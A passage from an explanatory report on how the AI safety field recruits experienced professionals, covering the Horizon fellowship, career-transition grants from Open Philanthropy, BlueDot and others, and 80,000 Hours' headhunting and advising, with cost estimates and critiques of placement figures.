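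Hazell also wanted lawyers who knew technology, antitrust or liability law, and American national-security experts who had worked on treaties. He was also looking for people who had spent years in Washington and had a record of changing policy, preferably with bipartisan support. Someone with that experience knows which official can approve a proposal and which objections will block it. An AI researcher could spend years learning this, while the Washington veteran would probably need much less time to learn the basics of AI.

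Eleven of the twelve profiles on Hazell's list described people who already had a profession or a long working record. One of these required only ten years or more of professional experience, excellent management and interpersonal skills, and an interest in moving into policy. The exception was a strong writer suited to journalism, who could have been a recent graduate. Hazell stressed that many other people would also be welcome, and he did not estimate how many people the field needed in each role.

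By 2026 there was still little public information about hiring in governance. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts and documents, called Clarke's post the most comprehensive public source its author had found, but warned that the situation might have changed since. Newer unpublished data pointed to a strong need for experienced political operators and for people who understood both technology and policy. This agrees with Hazell's list, though he commented on a draft of the review, so the two sources aren't fully independent. The review also noted that some of the most desirable skills are hard to learn by reading, so employers often expect experience inside government.

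### The Horizon fellowship

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, tries to give technical experts that experience. Its founders set it up in 2022 because lawmakers couldn't keep up with new technology, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* (2023). Horizon trains people who know a subject such as AI or biotechnology and helps them find a place in a federal agency, a congressional office or a Washington think tank for one or two years. The host organisation supervises the fellow and decides what she works on, but Horizon pays her, so the host doesn't have to fund a salary.

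According to the listings site Opportunity Desk, fellows starting in 2027 will earn $78,000 at the junior level, $130,000 at the ordinary level and at least $190,000 at the senior level. All fellows also receive $17,000 towards benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. An experienced engineer might still take a pay cut, but she could pay a mortgage on the fellowship. That would have been much harder on the $22,000 that MATS scholars received for a summer.

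Horizon's process is slower than the Taskforce's was. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertised the 2027 cohort in July 2026. Fellows train from January to March, look for a host in April and May, and usually start work in the summer. Someone who applied that July would therefore wait almost a year to start work, which is still much shorter than the composite student's seven to ten years.

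Horizon's self-reported results look good. It reported in a 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate*, that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training another 35 that year, its largest cohort so far. It claimed that every fellow had found a host. In its call for the 2027 cohort, it said that over 90% of former fellows had gone on to full-time jobs in policy or government.

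Horizon's figures don't show how many of its placements would have been unlikely without the programme. Its fellows had to be expert enough to win a place and interested enough in policy to move to Washington, so some would have found policy jobs anyway, although perhaps later or in less useful offices. The total also overstates how many people Horizon brought into AI policy, because some fellows work on biotechnology or other subjects. Still, the 90% figure suggests that few fellows treated the placement as a break from their old careers.

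### What slows an employer down

Security vetting can rule out a qualified person for years. Everyone who joins the AI Security Institute needs a criminal-record check and basic clearance, and some posts require more. According to the Institute's *Careers* page, the middle levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. For one post on chemical and biological risks, advertised in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, the Institute needed someone who could pass the highest level, which it said was largely restricted to British nationals.

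The Institute is more flexible where specialists are scarce. It can hire almost any nationality for technical posts and will sponsor visas, but other staff have to meet the civil service's nationality rules, which allow Commonwealth citizens and people with permission to settle in Britain, among others. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds similar obstacles in the United States and the European Union. Some public posts there require citizenship, clearance, or a degree in law or policy, and people who work on governance generally have to live in or near Washington or Brussels.

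Location matters more to a 45-year-old with a family than to most students. In May 2024 the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit people there. In 2026 the Institute's careers page lists London and six other locations in Britain. The same year, Irving announced that he was leaving for family reasons and moving back to the Bay Area, where he would start an alignment research nonprofit. Gal had also stepped down as research director. An institute that gets much of its expertise from a few senior people has to replace them when they leave, and in *Reflections on AISI* Irving invited experienced research directors to take over his job.

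### What helps a specialist start quickly

The Taskforce's first researchers had an easily explained task, which was to test specific models for specific dangers before a set date. A machine-learning engineer can start on that without first deciding which theory of AI safety is right. Irving, by contrast, asked before he joined what he would work on, since other people were already doing evaluations, and someone asked him what he thought. He wrote a long list on a whiteboard. He could do this because he had worked in machine learning for years and knew the open problems in safety, whereas an engineer new to safety would have needed someone else to write the list.

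Newcomers to government also need to learn how it works. Hogarth recruited Ollie Ilott from the prime minister's office to direct the Taskforce because Ilott was known for building good teams and understood the civil service. Irving later described meetings where machine-learning researchers, lawyers, civil servants and policy staff worked out how the government should deal with AI. Each could contribute before learning the others' professions. In AI safety, colleagues can similarly supply much of the context a newcomer lacks, meaning familiarity with the field's arguments, organisations and norms. A small organisation may have nobody free to do this, so it has a reason to reject an experienced applicant who would need the help.

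The first specialists in a new institution probably have the hardest time. In 2023 Rajkumar was his department's only frontier AI researcher. By 2026 the Institute had £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff, so a new researcher could join an established team. Irving also thought that friction with the rest of government had fallen in many ways during his two years at the Institute, because each success persuaded officials to give the team more freedom.

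## Grants that pay for a change of career

A career-transition grant covers a person's living or study costs while they change field. It can support an engineer who isn't ready for a job at an organization like the AI Security Institute, or who doesn't know which job to look for. Open Philanthropy began offering individuals such funding in 2020, but at first it mainly helped people early in their careers go to graduate school.

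### From graduate study to any career stage

*Open Philanthropy*, an article by Leo and Pablo in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, dates the original page for Open Philanthropy's early-career funding programme to 31 August 2020. The announcement of a later round, *Open Philanthropy's Early-Career Funding for Individuals Interested in Improving the Long-Term Future*, still described the money as primarily for graduate study, though other one-off ways of building career capital could qualify. Open Philanthropy's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* gives a February 2021 total of about $1.8 million over two years. A year later, Open Philanthropy recommended about $4.8 million, also over two years.

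The university calendar shaped the application process. Bastian Stern, who worked on the programme, explained that graduate students usually have to accept their offers in mid-April, so a deadline in mid-March would have left his team about four weeks to decide. The team set the deadline for 21 January 2022, then moved it to 1 June, and later dropped it. Open-ended applications suit people with jobs because they have no reason to time their resignations to the academic year.

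The programme got its new name, "career development and transition funding", after November 2022 and probably by December 2023. Stern's list of forum posts, which appears to run from newest to oldest, puts the announcement above an appeal to grantees who lost funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Hazell's list of December 2023 already promoted grants for changing career.

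Under the new name, Open Philanthropy explicitly accepted people later in their careers and merged a separate biosecurity scholarship into the programme. In practice, the programme changed less than the new name suggests, because Open Philanthropy had already been paying for things other than degrees and expected graduate study to remain a large share of the grants.

### Who can apply and what they must show

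Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* pays for activities including degrees, unpaid internships, independent study, professional certificates, postdoctoral work and periods of career exploration. In July 2026 the programme was open to people in any country whose careers could help reduce global catastrophic risks, and Coefficient Giving was particularly interested in AI and biological threats.

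It also gives nine examples of possible applicants, four of whom clearly have established careers. A former senior machine-learning engineer at an AI company wants six months to learn about AI risk and look into jobs. A software engineer wants three months to earn information security certificates, and an experienced management consultant wants three months to explore options and apply for jobs. A professor in a technical field wants a one-year sabbatical to look for ways to contribute to AI safety or governance. The other examples include a final-year undergraduate who hopes to do a master's or a doctorate, and a computational biologist with a PhD who wants four months to learn about DNA synthesis screening, the practice of checking whether orders for manufactured DNA contain dangerous sequences.

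These people would take very different risks. A professor on sabbatical normally has a post to return to. The biologist is moving to a specific topic close to what she already knows, so four months may be enough. The consultant's plan is the least certain, since she would spend the grant finding out whether a suitable job exists for her.

An application consists of a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a short budget, a CV and, where relevant, an academic transcript. In 2025 Open Philanthropy allowed 500 words each for the proposal and the statement. Coefficient Giving aims to decide within about six weeks and sometimes interviews applicants by video. It prefers people who have thought deeply about catastrophic risk and have the skills to contribute substantially. Applicants can propose plans that are uncertain or even unlikely to work, but they must explain how the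 proposed activity could lead to useful work.

The preference for people who have already thought about the subject favours students from AI safety groups over professionals who have only recently become interested. Coefficient Giving seems not to apply this preference very strictly, since the former machine-learning engineer in its examples wants the grant partly to gain context. Another criterion is that the money should make a difference, so Coefficient Giving may reject a promising applicant who has equivalent funding elsewhere.

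Under Open Philanthropy's 2025 rules, a grantee who takes a full-time job before the grant ends normally returns a share of the money proportional to the time left. If she joins a paid fellowship or takes temporary work, she pauses the grant and resumes it afterwards, usually with a total delay of no more than six months. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a $30,000 grant for six months of full-time study. If the grantee works 20 hours a week elsewhere for the last two months, she can either study for a seventh month to make up the time or return $5,000.

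These rules prevent a funder from paying for time an employer already pays for. They also leave a grantee who finds a job early with no grant money if the job doesn't last.

### What the published totals cover

Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, put the programme's total since 2022 at $6,412,496 in November 2024. Open Philanthropy reported a total of $6,725,013 in April 2025, and Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* gave $7,486,651 in June 2025, both also counted from 2022. The total grew by about $1.07 million in seven months, though this may partly reflect slow reporting, because the April total covers the same years as the November one, 2022 to 2024.

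The totals are a poor measure of spending on mid-career people. They include grants for careers addressing any global catastrophic risk, and they combine funding for a student's doctorate with funding for an engineer's three months of retraining. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures did not give the number of grants, the median size or a breakdown by career stage alongside the totals. The June figure would represent about 250 grants if the average was $30,000, but only 75 if it was $100,000.

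Open Philanthropy also did not explain whether the later totals include the $4.8 million for early-career people that it reported separately in February 2022. If they do, nearly two-thirds of the $7.5 million went to a programme explicitly for people at the start of their careers.

Coefficient Giving describes what happened to four recipients, including the following three. Alexandra Souly left her job as a software engineer at Microsoft after taking a BlueDot course and used a grant for a master's degree in machine learning. She then did an internship and joined what is now the AI Security Institute. Robi Rahman, previously a chemical engineer, did four months of part-time study and internships and later became a data scientist at Epoch AI. Cecil Abungu used one grant to move from constitutional law to AI governance research, then received a second for a doctorate.

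The fourth, Bryce Cai, had co-founded a biology software company. He received money for three to six months but changed his plan when the nonprofit SecureBio offered him an internship, which became a full-time job testing AI models for biological risks. Cai estimates that his move would have taken several months longer without the grant, which suggests that he would probably have made it anyway. Coefficient Giving chose success stories, so the four profiles don't show how often recipients find work, and none mentions more than a few years in an earlier career.

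Open Philanthropy also paid for projects that build society's capacity to deal with transformative AI, and it wanted to help new people enter the field, including those from professions outside computer science. The hypothetical examples in its call for projects include a weekly London meetup for mid-career professionals, a New York reading group for machine-learning engineers and an online course for software engineers who want to protect advanced AI systems from theft. Individuals and organisations could both apply, but the money was mainly for running a meetup or a course. Someone who wanted to resign and retrain would need a transition grant.

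### The Long-Term Future Fund's grants

The Long-Term Future Fund also gave money to individuals. It was part of EA Funds, a group of charitable funds connected with effective altruism, and specialised in small and speculative projects. Between January 2022 and April 2023 it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, an average of about $37,000 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). It accepted 37% of applications, and its median response time was 29 days.

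Much of the money, including $316,000 for MATS, went to organisations, events and people already doing research. But the list also contains many grants for changing career or learning the skills for a new one. Six of them show how much the amounts varied.

| Purpose | Length | Grant | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for a job in alignment | 12 months | $110,000 | $9,200 |
| Move from academic philosophy to alignment research | 12 months | $60,000 | $5,000 |
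| Move into technical alignment research | 12 months | $25,000 | $2,100 |
| Move into technical safety through a set curriculum and a project | 6 months | $65,000 | $10,800 |
| Move from mathematics to AI safety | 3 months | $5,300 | $1,800 |
| Learn about technical safety and test personal fit | 3 months | $1,000 | $300 |

The smaller grants can't have replaced a professional salary in a rich country. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, used 30% below industry pay as a rough guide when setting stipends. He wanted to pay enough that talented people wouldn't all choose industry, but not so much that the fund attracted people who mainly wanted money with little supervision. He also thought self-employed people should receive about 20 to 40% more than employees, to cover costs such as health insurance and payroll taxes.

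A 30% pay cut would leave a Bay Area software engineer on median 2020 pay with about $155,000 a year, or $13,000 a month, which is more than any of the six people received. The fund may have paid some of them less because they had savings, lived somewhere cheap or were early in their careers, but its one-line descriptions rarely give such details. Another 52 grantees, who received a total of $1.41 million, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. This makes it hard for outsiders to count the career changers or find out what they did next.

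### What a household risks

A calculation with invented figures shows how a grant affects someone who already earns a good salary. Each month, an engineer takes home $9,000, her partner takes home $4,000, and they spend $10,000. She resigns to study for six months on a $30,000 grant, the amount in Open Philanthropy's example, and pays no tax on it. She has a 40% chance of starting a job in AI safety nine months after resigning. Otherwise, she returns to her old kind of work after 12 months, at her old pay.

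expected loss = monthly pay × (chance of success × months without pay if she succeeds + chance of failure × months without pay if she fails) − grant

With these figures, she can expect to lose $9,000 × (0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 12) = $97,200 in pay. The $30,000 grant replaces a little under a third of that, leaving an expected loss of $67,200.

| | AI safety job after 9 months | Old kind of work after 12 months |
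|---|---|---|
| Lost pay | $81,000 | $108,000 |
| Lost pay minus grant | $51,000 | $78,000 |
| Savings used | $24,000 | $42,000 |

The household needs $42,000 in savings before she resigns, because she can't know which outcome she will get. For the first six months, the couple spend only $1,000 a month more than they receive. When the grant ends, the gap rises to $6,000 a month. If the AI safety job pays $2,000 a month less than her old one, she loses another $24,000 every year she stays.

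A better chance of success reduces the expected loss only a little. At 70% it would still be $59,100, because even a successful move involves nine months without pay. A quick job offer would help much more. If she started work after four months, she would return $10,000 of the grant, lose $16,000 overall and use only $4,000 of savings. She should apply for jobs as early as she can, preferably before she resigns.

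If a funder supported 100 such engineers, it would spend $3 million and 40 of them would get jobs in AI safety, although some of the 40 would have moved without a grant. The 100 households would lose a further $6.7 million in total. A student who would otherwise earn little loses far less during the same six months, so $30,000 may change her plans even though it wouldn't change the engineer's. A funder that wants more experienced people has to offer larger grants, find people with savings or shorten the time they spend without a job.

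### Whether to count on a second grant

In an online discussion of Open Philanthropy's programme, one commenter advised people not to leave a job for the promise of a year's funding. The commenter argued that career changes usually take longer than a year, and that a second year's funding might depend on whether the grantee's work suited the political priorities or reputation of Open Philanthropy and its donors. They recommended asking for two or three years at the start, or finding another funder as a fallback, and said they would give little weight to informal assurances from staff about later support.

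An Open Philanthropy staff member who worked on the programme replied that the grants were one-off by default, and that most recipients seemed to understand this, since they hadn't applied again. Most grants lasted less than a year, with doctorates the main exception. When the programme paid for independent research, staff sometimes told recipients that renewal was unlikely. The staff member guessed that most recipients found paid positions within a year.

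The commenter accepted that short grants were often reasonable but worried about what would follow, because few organisations had money to hire people for work the commenter considered good. The commenter also admitted to speculating about Open Philanthropy's motives. Neither the commenter nor the staff member thought a grantee should count on a second grant. They disagreed about whether a year is long enough to find a job, and neither offered data on how long recipients took. Experienced people can have trouble finding AI safety work even after a grant, so anyone deciding whether to resign needs better evidence than the staff member's guess.

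The Long-Term Future Fund's experience supports the warning, even without assuming political motives. According to Bergal and colleagues, the fund raised its standards at the end of 2022 because less money was available. By its own ratings, 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would have fallen below the new bar. In July 2023 it had $992,871 in reserve, about a month's spending at its recent rate, and had put roughly the bottom 40% of otherwise acceptable grants on hold. Someone who had resigned in early 2022 and expected to renew a one-year grant would have faced tougher competition. Open Philanthropy had provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, so the fund wasn't a fully independent fallback for people Open Philanthropy had rejected.

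### New funders and terms in 2026

BlueDot began offering much larger transition grants in 2026. In March, BlueDot's *The Bridge* described a scheme, still in development, for people with a strong record who were ready to leave their careers. In April, the terms in its *Career Transition Grants* limited applications to people in BlueDot's network, such as those who had taken or helped to teach its courses. By November, anyone could apply except people in countries where BlueDot can't send money, including India and China.

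In November BlueDot was offering grants of $20,000 to $200,000, and had awarded $5.3 million across 84 grants, an average of about $63,000. That total was already more than two-thirds of what Open Philanthropy had reported for its programme between 2022 and June 2025, though BlueDot's figure also includes biosecurity. BlueDot's *Grants* lists another 1,359 "rapid grants", worth a total of $4.3 million. These average about $3,200 and pay for small projects, events and tests of an idea.

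BlueDot expects grantees to work full time on their career change and to report progress every week. An application takes about 45 minutes, and a decision takes about two weeks. Applicants have to show recent work or other concrete steps towards the field, but they don't need a fixed career plan. They can qualify even if they could change careers without the grant, as long as it would let them start sooner or attempt something more ambitious. Grantees who find a full-time job return any unspent money.

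BlueDot differs most clearly from Coefficient Giving on degrees. It generally won't pay for a master's or a doctorate, because it thinks most people have more direct ways into useful work, so its grants fit the engineer's plan better than the student's. With $63,000 instead of $30,000, the household in the example would need $9,000 of savings to last 12 months, compared with $42,000. But BlueDot doesn't report how experienced its 84 grantees were, so the grants may also have gone to recent graduates.

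Coefficient Giving kept its own programme open. In May 2026 it arranged to evaluate applications jointly with BlueDot for several weeks, though Coefficient Giving would still make the final decision. Anyone who applied to both funders in those weeks might not have received two independent judgements.

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of its managers explained that they had other work they considered more valuable, and that other funders now offered many similar grants, including grants for changing career. Grants to individuals had also sometimes caused legal complications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. The managers planned to spend about $2.8 million on existing applicants and other projects and give about $0.9 million to a successor.

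That successor is the Transformative AI Fund. Individuals can apply, and most grants will be below $150,000, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The fund's staff think the field already has plenty of courses, fellowships and grants for learning new skills, but too few organisations to employ the people who complete them, so they want to help founders start more organisations. An engineer with a project to launch is therefore a better fit for the fund than one who wants six months to study.

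## Headhunting and career advice for experienced people

A career-transition grant supports someone while she looks for a job. Headhunting, which means finding candidates for a specific role without waiting for them to apply, could let her avoid stopping work at all. In the household example, an engineer who started an AI safety job nine months after resigning lost $51,000 even with a grant. If an employer had found her before she resigned, she could have changed jobs without missing a month's pay.

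### Why 80,000 Hours stopped headhunting and started again

80,000 Hours began headhunting in 2018. In 2019 and 2020 its headhunters held about 534 calls with possible candidates and drew up lists of names for roughly 174 roles. Some lists took a few minutes, but one headhunter spent several months on a search for the chief executive's office at a leading AI laboratory. Employers later hired about 23 people from the lists, or one for every seven or eight roles. 80,000 Hours made no claim about how many of them would have got the jobs anyway.

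In *80,000 Hours Annual Review*, Todd (2021) explained that he had merged the headhunters and careers advisers into one team because their work had begun to overlap. The merged team stopped headhunting in January 2021 because 80,000 Hours had too many programmes for its size and its early data suggested that advising did more good for the money.

Two members of the team, Niel Bowerman and Michelle Hutchinson, described the comparison on the Effective Altruism Forum. They had tried headhunting and approaching people who looked well suited to particular careers. Their best guess was that neither worked as well as talking to people who applied through the website. Applicants filled in a form, so advisers could pick the ones they could help most and knew a good deal about them before the call. Bowerman and Hutchinson were fairly uncertain about this, and hoped to return to headhunting within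 a few years. Most of 80,000 Hours' readers were early in their careers, so relying on applications meant mostly hearing from younger people.

80,000 Hours restarted headhunting in 2023 and for a time called it "sourcing". In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, it said it did so because its advisers had got to know many more people, there were more jobs in AI safety, policy and security, and it had come to think transformative AI was more likely to arrive soon, which made programmes with quick results more attractive. This is unusually direct evidence that shorter timelines affected a recruitment programme. They may not have been decisive, though, since a larger network and more vacancies would have made headhunting more useful anyway.

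### From an employer's request to a list of names

80,000 Hours' *Headhunting Associate / Specialist*, a job advertisement from the summer of 2026, describes how a search usually works. The headhunter talks to the employer's hiring manager for 15 to 30 minutes about the kind of person they want, or reads the manager's comments on a first list of candidates. The headhunter then uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write a rubric for scoring candidates. An AI system searches a database of more than 16,000 people, and the headhunter looks through the top 100 to 300, removes the weak matches, adds anyone else who might suit the job, and sends the resulting list to the hiring manager.

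The hiring manager then contacts the people she likes and invites them to apply or to suggest someone else. In its 2025 review, 80,000 Hours said it neither tried to persuade candidates to take a job nor helped employers assess them. An engineer on the list therefore still has to pass the employer's interviews and tests.

A good match depends on whether the candidate cares about the problem, has the skills and would accept the job. Whether someone would accept is harder to judge for a 45-year-old than for a new graduate, because the older candidate may have a family, a high salary and a senior title. 80,000 Hours' *Talent Database Lead*, another advertisement from 2026, lists seniority and willingness to consider particular roles among the information in its database that most needs improvement.

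The headhunters of 2019 and 2020 also learned that they needed direct access to the hiring manager. They placed fewer people at large organisations where they knew only someone else on the team. Some hiring managers wanted a combination of skills that hardly anyone had, so the headhunter had to find out which requirements they would drop. An employer that asks for five years of machine learning experience might accept three, which could open the job to an engineer who switched to the field mid-career.

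### How many searches led to a hire

80,000 Hours ran 98 searches in 2023 and 129 in 2024. The average list grew from about 14 names to about 31. By the time it published its review in 2025, it had completed 491 searches since the restart and knew of 24 placements on which a search had some counterfactual effect. A counterfactual placement is a hire that probably wouldn't have happened without the programme that claims credit for it.

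The simplest estimate is 24 placements from 491 searches, or 4.9%, which is about one in 20. This is probably too low, because hiring often takes several months and many of the searches were so recent that the employers wouldn't yet have chosen anyone. Subtracting the 2023 and 2024 figures leaves 264 searches in 2025, more than half the total. 80,000 Hours ran 100 of these between April and June. Its previous record for a quarter was 47, so it ran at most 47 between January and March and at least 117 after June.

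If all 24 placements came from the 227 searches in 2023 and 2024, the rate would be 10.6%. Correcting for the delay between search and hire could not raise the rate above that, since some of the 2025 searches had probably produced hires by then.

Employers and candidates may also fail to report a hire. 80,000 Hours thinks the true number of placements from its job board, a separate service, could be up to three times the number it recorded. If the same were true of headhunting, the true number would be as high as 72 and the success rate about 15%. But 80,000 Hours didn't publish such an estimate for headhunting, where it is in closer contact with employers and may miss fewer hires.

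Headhunting could be cheap even at the lowest placement rate. A headhunter who ran five searches a week for 46 weeks would complete 230 a year and make about 11 placements. At the London salaries advertised in 2026, £84,000 to £109,000, her pay would come to roughly £7,500 to £9,700 per placement. This excludes the cost of the software, the database and the advisers who got to know the candidates. Her pay per placement would be far below the $63,000 average of BlueDot's transition grants, but those grants pay for things a headhunter can't provide, such as six months for an engineer to learn machine learning.

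### Deciding whether a search made the difference

80,000 Hours attributed 15 placements to its searches in 2025, up to the time of the review. In each case, the employer hired someone it hadn't otherwise been considering and who hadn't applied by another route. This test is sensible, and stricter than counting everyone on a list who got the job. But it relies on 80,000 Hours and the employer to judge what would have happened without the search, including whether the candidate might have seen the advertisement a week later and applied. Both have reasons to think the search was useful.

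80,000 Hours also concluded that these roles probably wouldn't have been filled otherwise. This claim is much stronger than its test supports, because an employer that had never heard of the successful candidate may still have had a good runner-up.

The gain to AI safety depends on both people:

gain = (recruit's work in the new job + runner-up's work elsewhere) − (runner-up's work in the new job + recruit's work in her old job)

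Suppose, with invented numbers, that the recruit would do work worth 10 points to AI safety in the new job. The runner-up would do 8 points of work there, or 6 points in another AI safety job. If the recruit comes from a bank, where her work is worth nothing to AI safety, the gain is 10 + 6 − 8 − 0 = 8 points. If she comes from an AI safety job where she was doing 7 points of work, the gain is only 1 point, though it would be larger if her old employer found a good replacement. If there was no runner-up and the post would have stayed empty, hiring the banker gains 10 points.

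Each of these could count as one counterfactual placement. 80,000 Hours reported 24 such placements but didn't say how many of the people came from outside AI safety or how much experience they had. The figure is therefore good evidence that headhunting changed some hiring decisions, but much weaker evidence that it brought mid-career people into the field.

80,000 Hours has sometimes revised its own judgements. For 2020, Todd reported a net gain of 11 "top plan changes", the organisation's term for the most valuable career moves it had influenced. The team had added 12 and removed an older one that it no longer thought met its criteria.

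### Five-minute searches

Until 2025, each search took a staff member two to five hours. In late April that year, 80,000 Hours introduced an automated version. The hiring manager filled in a form, a large language model produced a list, and a person checked it and sent it within one or two working days. A search could now take as little as five minutes of staff time. 80,000 Hours said it could comfortably produce 10 to 20 lists a week, and that the main limit was now the number of useful jobs to fill.

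80,000 Hours was very unsure whether the automated lists were as good as manual ones, and staff still sorted some of them by hand. It began to track how satisfied hiring managers were and how many strong candidates on the lists were new to them. Saving three hours on a search is worth little if the employer misses a much better candidate who would have stayed for years.

By early 2026 80,000 Hours was putting more effort into searches run by headhunters using AI. Its *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025 explained that a few excellent searches for the best organisations seemed more valuable than many good ones. The headhunters also expected to use what they learned to improve the automatic tool. In the last quarter of 2025 they ran fewer searches so they could hire a product specialist, but still produced 647 "strong new leads", meaning people a hiring manager hadn't known about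 and went on to contact.

By the summer of 2026, 80,000 Hours was again telling job applicants to expect to spend two to five hours on each search. AI now did more of the reading, so the headhunter could spend that time on the employer's needs and the best candidates. In the second quarter of 2026, the team ran 187 searches for 79 organisations, 51% more searches than in the first quarter. Hiring managers contacted suggested candidates more than 2,000 times, about 11 per search.

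80,000 Hours estimated a one-in-six chance that the list it sent an employer included the person eventually hired. Roughly half of the people hired had never been in its database, and for its most important searches the share was closer to two-thirds. The overall figures imply that when the eventual hire was in the database, the headhunters listed them about a third of the time.

80,000 Hours' headhunting service is likely to miss an engineer at a bank who has never used the organisation's services. According to an earlier advertisement for someone to lead it, the headhunting service would find candidates through the advisers' network. In 2026, 80,000 Hours wanted to add people through its other services and through partnerships with fellowships and training programmes. This would help employers find people who had already taken a step towards the field, but it would do less for professionals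 who hadn't.

De Santis reported in *80 000 hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* in August 2026 that the service had helped place more than 40 people since 2025. These shouldn't be added to the earlier 24, because she didn't describe them as counterfactual and some people may be in both totals. About 575 searches are known from 2025 and the first half of 2026, which gives a placement rate of roughly 7%.

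That is well below one in six. Some employers hadn't finished hiring, some may never have filled the job, and others may not have reported whom they chose. The one-in-six figure measures how well headhunters predict hires, and only some of those hires depend on the list, since an employer may have hired someone on it who had already applied on her own.

### Advisers look for people who could contribute soon

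Career advisers help a person who wants to change careers compare options, and may introduce her to someone in the field, whereas headhunters look for someone to fill a particular vacancy. Between 2022 and 2024, annual applications to 80,000 Hours' advising service rose from 5,663 to 9,444, while the number of calls fell from 1,423 to 1,317. The advisers had become much more selective even before they changed their policy in 2025.

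In the year that 80,000 Hours narrowed its overall focus to AGI, its advisers raised the bar for applicants, which cut calls by about 20%. They also began offering calls to talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon, whether or not those people had applied. In 2021 the team had stopped approaching people who hadn't applied. A higher bar doesn't necessarily favour experienced people, since an adviser might see more potential in a brilliant student than in a competent manager. The direct approaches are better evidence of a turn towards experienced people, because the advisers chose whom to approach partly by how soon they could help.

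80,000 Hours reported that people who had calls in 2024 rated the calls' usefulness at 6.03 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.91 in 2020. The ratings don't show whether the calls led people to change jobs, because someone can find a call very useful and still stay in their old job, or take a job they would have found anyway. 80,000 Hours didn't report how many people it approached, how old they were or how many changed jobs.

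The service remained small, with four advisers at the end of 2025. They aimed to hold about 300 calls in the first quarter of 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Open position* invited applications in May 2026 for up to three more advisers, each of whom would eventually hold 10 to 12 calls a week. The team was considering experiments such as reaching more senior people and making small grants to help people change career. The new advisers might also measure whether advising works.

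In a strategy document from the same month, 80,000 Hours said its audience was typically 18 to 45. It wrote its website mostly for younger readers but tried to serve the whole range through its advisers, headhunters and job board. It reasoned that younger people are more willing to change careers and that older people can often contribute sooner. In 2020 it had directed at least half its effort at people aged 20 to 35. The range was therefore wider by 2026, but it still included students, and a 50-year-old engineer was still older than the typical audience.

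### Three services for people with established careers

Other organisations had already begun to help the people 80,000 Hours reached least. Successif started in May 2022 as EA Pathfinder. High Impact Professionals had a directory of job-seekers and a six-week course by 2023. The Centre for Effective Altruism introduced a four-day career bootcamp in 2025. All three helped people who wanted to do more good with their careers, without requiring them to choose AI safety.

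| | Successif | High Impact Professionals | Four-day bootcamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | People with at least 5 years' experience | Working professionals | Mostly people with at least 5 years' experience |
| What they do | Mentoring, workshops, peer groups and job matching | Write a career plan and work on obstacles with other participants | Compare careers, get feedback and draft applications |
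| Time | Calls throughout the career change | Weekly meetings for 6 weeks | 20–30 hours over 4 days |
| Focus on AI | Separate AI track from 2023 | No preferred cause | No preferred cause |
| Reported figures | 102 former advisees by 2023 | Over 750 people in its directory in 2023 | 8.9 out of 10 for likelihood of recommending it, 2026 |

None of the figures in the last row counts people who moved into AI safety.

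Successif found that people considering a change often feared taking a pay cut, moving their family to another city, or having less independence in a more junior role. Others didn't know that their skills were useful. For example, Successif thought a good project manager with no background in machine learning could help an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its mentors offered information about the field and coaching to build confidence. Some workshops were for women, whom it had often seen apply for jobs below their level.

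Successif sometimes recommended an indirect route. Someone who wanted to audit AI systems for catastrophic risks might first take an ordinary AI auditing job, then move when a better post opened. She would build career capital and keep earning a salary, but she could take years longer to be ready for the work she wanted. Successif nevertheless gave shortening AI timelines and growing public and political attention to AI as reasons for its AI track. It reported that 38 of the 102 people it advised in its first year had expressed interest in AI safety and 44 in global health, though they could choose more than one subject.

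Successif assessed its work through in-depth interviews with 24 former advisees and an anonymous survey twice a year. A commenter on its introduction, who had worked at companies offering management training, pointed out that people often said such coaching had helped them, but it was much harder to show that they had become better managers. Successif could answer that many of its advisees' obstacles were psychological, so feeling more confident was part of the result. But a funder trying to staff AI safety organisations would still need to know whether the advisees got jobs.

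The Centre for Effective Altruism's bootcamp is the shortest of the three. Its 2025 page, *Make your high-impact career pivot*, offered a choice of four consecutive weekdays or two full weekends, with five to eight hours of work a day, only one or two of them on calls. An engineer could attend on weekends without taking time off, whereas the summer 2022 MATS programme lasted nearly fifteen weeks.

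On the first day of the 2026 version, participants work out how their achievements might carry over to other jobs and write a main plan and two alternatives. On the second day they compare problems and roles, partly by using a weighted factor model, in which they score each option on several criteria and multiply each score by that criterion's importance. On the third day they draft applications or test a possible career with a small project. By the end of the fourth day they have submitted an application, messaged a useful contact or written an action plan, and they can ask for a partner to check on their progress every week.

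That is enough time to apply for a job, but not to learn an unfamiliar one. The bootcamp doesn't teach AI safety as a subject, so a software engineer who chooses the field will still need to learn its arguments and probably some technical skills. Operations staff may be able to move more directly. In 2026 the organisers added a version for them and organisational leaders, including chiefs of staff, project managers and finance specialists.

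According to the 2026 edition of *Make your high-impact career pivot*, people who knew little about effective altruism tended to gain more from the bootcamp. That makes it a promising way to reach engineers missing from 80,000 Hours' database. The page lists seven organisations where former participants work, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the Centre for Effective Altruism itself. It doesn't give the number of participants or placements, and some of those people might have got their jobs without the bootcamp. The 8.9 rating came from a survey at the end of the four-day bootcamp, before most participants could have changed careers.

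### Helping people who keep their jobs

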